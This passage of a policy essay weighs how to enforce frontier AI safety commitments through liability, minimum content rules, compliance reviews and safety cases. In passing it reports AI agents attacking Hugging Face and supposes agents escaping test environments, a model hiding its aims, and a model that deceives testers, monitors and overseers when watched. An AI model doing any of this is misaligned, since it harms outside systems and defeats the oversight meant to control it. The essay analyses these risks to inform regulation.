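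Citing Bennear's study among others, the National Academies conclude that these gains may be difficult to sustain, because planning turns into a paperwork exercise at some companies once they have fixed the easy problems. They also warn that there is little systematic research comparing types of regulation, so nobody can say with much confidence whether planning laws work better or worse than the alternatives.

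Coglianese and Nash offer a plausible reason why planning worked at all. Some changes both reduce pollution and save money, but finding them takes time, so a busy manager may never look. Once the law requires her to look, it is in her interest to adopt the changes she finds. But experts at a conference Coglianese and Nash organized doubted that planning alone would persuade companies to make large investments or change their business strategy.

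If that explanation is correct, the pollution studies support only part of the case for AI safety policies. A duty to plan may well get a developer to notice an untested model or an unread log and fix the problem cheaply, but it is much less likely to make the developer hold back a profitable model. TD Bank's managers, for example, left known gaps open because closing them cost money.

### Ten specific promises or two vague ones

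A law that penalizes only broken promises can also make a developer's policy worse. Suppose Larkfield promises ten specific safeguards, such as running its full set of hacking tests on every model, including small updates. It keeps nine of these promises and breaks one. A fictional rival, Dunmore, promises only to "test models appropriately" and "maintain suitable security". It does a little of each, so no judge could find that it broke a promise.

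If the fine is $1 million for each broken promise, Larkfield pays $1 million and Dunmore pays nothing, although Larkfield has nine working safeguards and Dunmore has hardly any. Larkfield's lawyers will suggest making next year's policy more like Dunmore's.

A minimum content rule would change this. Suppose the law requires every policy to promise eight listed safeguards in specific terms and fines the developer $1 million for each one left out. Larkfield's ten promises include all eight, while Dunmore's wording is too vague to count as promising any of them.

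| | Larkfield | Dunmore |
|---|---|---|
| Promises | Ten specific | Two vague |
| Broken promises | One | None |
| Fine if only broken promises count | $1 million | Nothing |
| Fine with a minimum of eight safeguards | $1 million | $8 million |

Dunmore now has a strong reason to write a real policy, but Larkfield still has a reason to cut its own from ten promises to eight. If each promise has a 5% chance of being broken in a given year, each adds $50,000 to the expected annual fine, so dropping the two extra promises lowers that fine by $100,000. Developers then tend to promise no more than the legal minimum. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by setting lower fines for lapses in safeguards beyond the minimum, at least when the developer itself finds and reports the lapse.

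The example leaves out the benefits of promising more, such as the customers or recruits that specific commitments may attract. California has also not yet fined anyone under SB 53. Even so, some developers have behaved as the example predicts. Anthropic put less into its binding framework than into its voluntary policy, and the framework OpenAI designated under SB 53 lacks the clause that had caused the company trouble. Both companies gave other reasons, and avoiding fines may not have been the main one.

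SB 53's list of ten topics is a kind of minimum, but Dunmore could be vague about all ten. A stricter minimum could require only things that at least one developer has already promised in writing, though developers may not have kept those promises. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practices found across the twelve policies would score 54%, three times the median.

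Regulators of dangerous industries disagree about how detailed such a minimum should be. The US pipeline regulator at first let operators design much of their own safety programs, then added more specific requirements because of concerns about ambiguity and some operators' safety performance. British and Norwegian offshore regulators kept their requirements general because they feared that too much direction would make operators feel less responsible for safety.

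The British and Norwegian approach has an advantage in a field that changes as quickly as AI. But the National Academies point out that both countries require an offshore operator to satisfy the regulator, before starting work, that its safety plan rests on rigorous analysis, and that both regulators employ large expert staffs to examine the plans. An operator that submitted two vague promises would not be allowed to drill. California has no regulator in that role, so a developer there can publish a vague framework and release its model the same day.

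## Which standard suits which frontier safety commitment

A detailed minimum would stop a developer from promising almost nothing, but someone would still have to judge whether the developer kept its promises and whether they were good enough. Each standard that regulators apply to banks, carmakers and data holders is poorly suited to some feature of frontier AI. Catastrophes are too rare for regulators to measure their frequency, they may cost more than any developer could pay, and nobody yet knows which procedures would prevent them.

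### Three hundred years without a catastrophe

To show from results alone that a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe was below 1% a year, a regulator would need about 300 company-years (one developer operating for one year) without a catastrophe. Twelve developers would take 25 years to reach that total. The estimate comes from the rule of three, which was also used to calculate the mileage that driverless cars need.

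The record so far therefore proves little. If twelve developers had each operated for three years without a catastrophe, those 36 company-years would rule out only a yearly risk above about 8% per developer. Even at a yearly risk of 1% each, twelve developers would have about a 70% chance of causing at least one catastrophe within a decade.

Like Waymo's figures, these depend on conditions staying the same, but new models bring new abilities. They also depend on each company-year being independent, but developers copy one another's methods. If all twelve companies share a flaw, a year without an incident at all of them may provide little more evidence than a year without one at a single company.

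Results are much more informative about frequent failures. Suppose Larkfield's agents escape from their test environment 80 times in one year and 40 times in the next, over the same number of similar tests. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large drop, so Larkfield has probably improved its containment. But outsiders can learn this only if someone reports the escapes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a system for reporting harmful events, because even perfectly designed policies cannot prevent every serious harm. The reporting rule in SB 53 would leave out most of Larkfield's escapes, since nobody was injured.

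### Harm too large to pay for

Liability gives a developer a reason to be careful before any harm occurs, and no official has to work out which precautions it should take. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that this makes liability the best main tool for governing AI. He was answering van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who thought liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators wrote proper rules. In Weil's view, the main problem is that developers and their customers get most of the benefits of AI while other people bear most of the risk, and liability makes developers pay for that risk.

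The economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) why making a company pay for the harm it causes works badly when the harm exceeds what it can pay. Suppose an AI developer called Larkfield has $20 billion in assets and a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. A safeguard costing $100 million a year would halve that chance. It would save the public an average of $500 million a year, so Larkfield ought to buy it. But Larkfield can lose only its $20 billion, so the safeguard would save the company an average of $10 million a year. If it cared only about its own losses, it would not buy the safeguard.

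One remedy is to require developers to insure the training and deployment of advanced systems, which Weil discusses in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in which he would propose that the required coverage grow with a model's dangerous abilities. If an insurer covered $200 billion of Larkfield's catastrophe, the safeguard would cut the insurer's expected payouts by $100 million a year. The insurer could lower Larkfield's premium by that amount, which would pay for the safeguard. The insurance would have to be compulsory, because a company that can escape most of a loss through bankruptcy has little reason to insure against it.

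The insurer would also have to know that the safeguard halves the risk, and it has no history of AI catastrophes to work this out from. It would have to judge whether Larkfield's safeguards were adequate, just as a regulator would.

Weil's other remedy is to charge developers more for near misses. Larkfield could pay for the $1 billion accident at the payments company, and a court could add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to reflect the catastrophe that the same fault might have caused. In the example, the risk of catastrophe costs the public an average of $1 billion a year. The court would have to add $10 billion to each award if accidents like this happened once every ten years, which Larkfield could pay, but $100 billion if they happened once a century, which it could not. Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his method fails for catastrophes unlikely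 to be preceded by near misses.

A US court might refuse to add even the $10 billion. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court warned that few punitive awards well above nine times the victim's loss would be constitutional. Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. Weil concedes this in a comment on the LessWrong post *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and would give most weight to accidents whose prevention also makes a catastrophe less likely. For example, Larkfield could prevent a repeat of the accident by blocking its agents from every payments company, but that would do nothing about a model that hides its aims.

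### When nobody knows which procedures are enough

A process standard applies before any harm occurs, and it applies equally to a developer that could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe. But it works only if somebody knows what a good procedure is. Bommasani and colleagues pointed to a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation" in 2025, and OpenAI still had no robust test for long-range autonomy in 2026.

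Developers' safety practices also change within months. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. By August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company had admitted that its safety rules were out of date and was rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A law that copied those rules in May would also have been out of date by August.

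Reed and colleagues see a related weakness in the EU's AI Act. A regulator can confirm that a company ran a test, completed the documents and reported its incidents without judging how well it did any of these things. Compliance then means completing the required steps, and whether that makes anyone safer depends on how well legislators predicted which steps would prevent harm. A fixed list can also require steps that make no sense for some uses.

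Reed and colleagues' more basic objection concerns AI systems that act on their own. Companies normally manage a risky technology by identifying the risks, putting safeguards in place, watching for failures and correcting them. The first two steps require people to foresee what the system might do, and the last two require them to understand what it did. An autonomous agent can be unpredictable, and its account of its reasons may be false. A company can therefore complete all four steps on paper and still have little control over the agent. Reed and colleagues are mainly concerned with companies that use AI, such as banks, but their objection can also apply to developers, even though a developer ought to understand its own model better than those companies do. OpenAI, for example, built the agents that attacked Hugging Face but learned about the attack from Hugging Face.

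A process standard can discourage a company from looking for problems, because close monitoring produces evidence that the company knew about a danger. A company that hardly monitors its systems can plausibly claim ignorance. This is a good reason for a law to specify how closely a developer must monitor its models, in addition to penalizing it for ignoring what it finds.

Reed and colleagues recommend technical limits on what an agent can do, because reviewing its decisions afterwards is not enough. They also want overseers to have live access to logs and perhaps the power to suspend a system. These measures are still procedures, but a reviewer can test whether they work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An assessor could check this by giving the order and timing the response.

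### A different standard for each kind of promise

A frontier safety policy contains several kinds of promises, so a judge does not have to choose one standard for the whole document.

| Promise | Suitable standard | What the standard leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test every model before release, or publish a report by a set date | Adherence | Whether the test or report is any good |
| Set thresholds and safeguards that keep catastrophic risk low | Adequacy review | How large the risk really is |
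| Keep agents inside a test environment, or block dangerous requests | Measured rate of failures | Rare catastrophes, and failures that nobody notices |
| Compensate people whom a model harms | Liability | Harm greater than the developer's assets and insurance |

Judging adherence works well for commitments to do something by a set date, because two reviewers with the same records should reach the same answer. For example, they can agree that Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late even if they disagree about how good the tests were.

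Adequacy is much harder to judge. Stelling and colleagues checked only whether each policy contained certain commitments. A reviewer judging adequacy also has to decide whether a threshold is low enough and whether the safeguards would stop a capable attacker, which requires access to the models and the people who tested them. A test limit needs the same kind of review. Anyone could see that xAI's model had exceeded the limit on lying, but deciding whether a score below 50% meant a model was safe took expert judgment.

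A developer should have to meet every standard that applies to it. Even if Larkfield follows an adequate policy, it can reasonably owe compensation when its model harms someone.

### What an outside compliance review could check

Homewood and colleagues describe the choices a developer would face in arranging a compliance review, including whom to hire. The four largest accounting firms have long checked compliance but know little about frontier AI, while evaluators such as METR understand the models but had not conducted such reviews when the paper appeared in 2025. A developer could hire both an accounting firm and an evaluator.

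The reviewer also needs something specific to check. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, a developer wants to keep its argument that a model is safe accurate after release. It could assign two people to monitor the argument, reconsider the possible threats every quarter and hold a meeting after each release. The reviewer would test a random selection of such controls and record whether each was in place. These controls make a vague aim checkable, but they also bring back the box-ticking problem, since the two monitors could attend every meeting and notice nothing. A developer that writes its own controls also gains the same advantage Facebook had over its assessor.

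Homewood and colleagues offer review packages at three levels of ambition. In the least demanding, an accounting firm reads high-level material such as organization charts and board minutes, the developer announces that a review took place, and no finding delays a release. The public would learn almost nothing from this. In the most demanding, the reviewers also interview staff, examine system logs and test live systems every year. The developer publishes a summary and holds back certain releases until it complies in the most important areas.

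Even a yearly review could miss several models. A review before each major release would catch problems at a more useful time, though Homewood and colleagues expect companies to resist any review that could delay a launch. Employees often behave better when they expect a reviewer, and with this timing they would do so when it matters most.

Thorough reviews have drawbacks. A reviewer who learns how a developer protects its models could leak information that helps a thief. Homewood and colleagues cite Benaroch's count of 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020, though the count covers all kinds of contractors. The fees and staff time may be too much for a small company. Employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, or because a record of what the company knew could help someone prove negligence. A reviewer who wants the job again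 next year has a reason to be lenient.

OpenAI has started to let outside assessors work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors and includes rules for disclosing conflicts of interest and resolving disputes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, describes principles that give a developer time to fix problems before the assessors publish them and allow it to ask for redactions. The delay is sensible when a report describes a security hole that criminals could use. Redactions are more worrying, as they were in METR's November review of Anthropic. OpenAI has also announced support for two California bills, one on independent safety assessment and one on standards for AI auditors. Common standards would make it harder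 for a developer to seek out a lenient reviewer.

### Safety cases

A compliance review cannot fix an inadequate policy. A safety case, which Waymo already uses for its cars, addresses adequacy because the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. According to Constantin, OpenAI's definition requires the developer to build this argument from specific claims that evidence can test, and to state the assumptions, uncertainties and remaining risk.

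In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases "an aspirational north star". The company conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings complexity that nobody designed. In November, OpenAI adopted safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

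Suppose Larkfield wants to test a model's hacking skills. Its main claim is that the test will not harm anyone outside the company. It supports this with three more specific claims: the test computers have no connection to the internet, staff check this before every run, and a monitor stops the run if an agent tries to reach an outside address. It also assumes nobody has brought a wireless device into the room.

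Reviewers can now apply every standard except liability. A compliance reviewer can look for records of the staff's checks, and an adequacy reviewer can ask whether the three claims are enough to support the main one. If an agent reaches an outside address, that result refutes the safety case even if nobody is hurt, and Larkfield should stop testing until it has a better safety case.

The strength of a safety case depends on how its claims combine. If it needs five independent claims to be true and each is 95% certain, the argument is about 77% certain. If any one of five safeguards would prevent a disaster, and each fails independently one time in 20, all five will fail together about once in three million cases. But safeguards rarely fail independently. A model that can tell when people are watching might deceive the testers, the monitoring software and the human overseers in the same way.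 The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, reports that some developers and researchers are exploring how to estimate residual risk from tests of individual safeguards. Those estimates will have to allow for shared weaknesses.

A developer that wants to release a model will tend to look for arguments for releasing it, so someone else has to examine its case. METR did this for Anthropic's risk report, and accepted the conclusion but not most of the reasoning.

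### Rewriting a vague promise

Suppose Larkfield writes in its policy that it "will apply appropriate safeguards before releasing powerful models". OpenAI used similar language in its 2025 Preparedness Framework, promising not to deploy a model with a High capability until the risks were "sufficiently minimized". An outsider would struggle to prove that either company had broken its promise.

Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing optional wording with commitments that take effect under stated conditions. Larkfield could rewrite its promise on cyberattack risk in four parts.

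| Part | New wording | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Before releasing any model or update, Larkfield will have outside testers make 300 varied attempts to get its help with a cyberattack. | Other dangers, and tricks the testers do not think of |
| Measure | No attempt may produce a working attack. | Attacks that succeed less than about 1% of the time, and partial help |
| Checker | A reviewer chosen by the state will examine the full records and publish a finding before the release. | Anything left out of the records |
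| Consequence | If an attempt succeeds, Larkfield will delay the release until it has fixed the fault and passed 300 new attempts. If it releases the model anyway, it will pay the state 10% of the model's revenue. | Harm to victims, and releases that are profitable despite the penalty |

The measure is less strict than it looks because, by the rule of three, 300 failed attempts are still consistent with a success rate of up to 1%. At that rate, about 100 of 10,000 similar attempts by criminals could succeed. Larkfield could lower the upper bound to 0.1% by paying for 3,000 attempts, but the bound would apply only to the kinds of attempts its testers made.

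Larkfield could also pass by luck. A model that fails on 1% of attempts has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 attempts without a failure. If Larkfield repeated the test without fixing anything, it would have roughly an even chance of passing at least once in 14 rounds. The reviewer should therefore publish every failed round and check that Larkfield fixed the fault before it tried again.

The penalty has a similar weakness, because Larkfield might willingly pay $200 million to release a model that brings in $2 billion. A court order stopping the release would be more effective. The victims of an attack would get nothing from the penalty and would still need a right to compensation.

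Larkfield could also drop the whole commitment just before it became inconvenient, since SB 53 requires only that it publish a justification. It could prevent this by promising that any weaker version will apply only to models whose training starts at least a year later. But this would keep an outdated test in force for a year, in a field where OpenAI had to rewrite its rules within months. Larkfield could let the state's reviewer approve an earlier change if the new test is at least as strict, but the reviewer would then have to judge whether each test is adequate.
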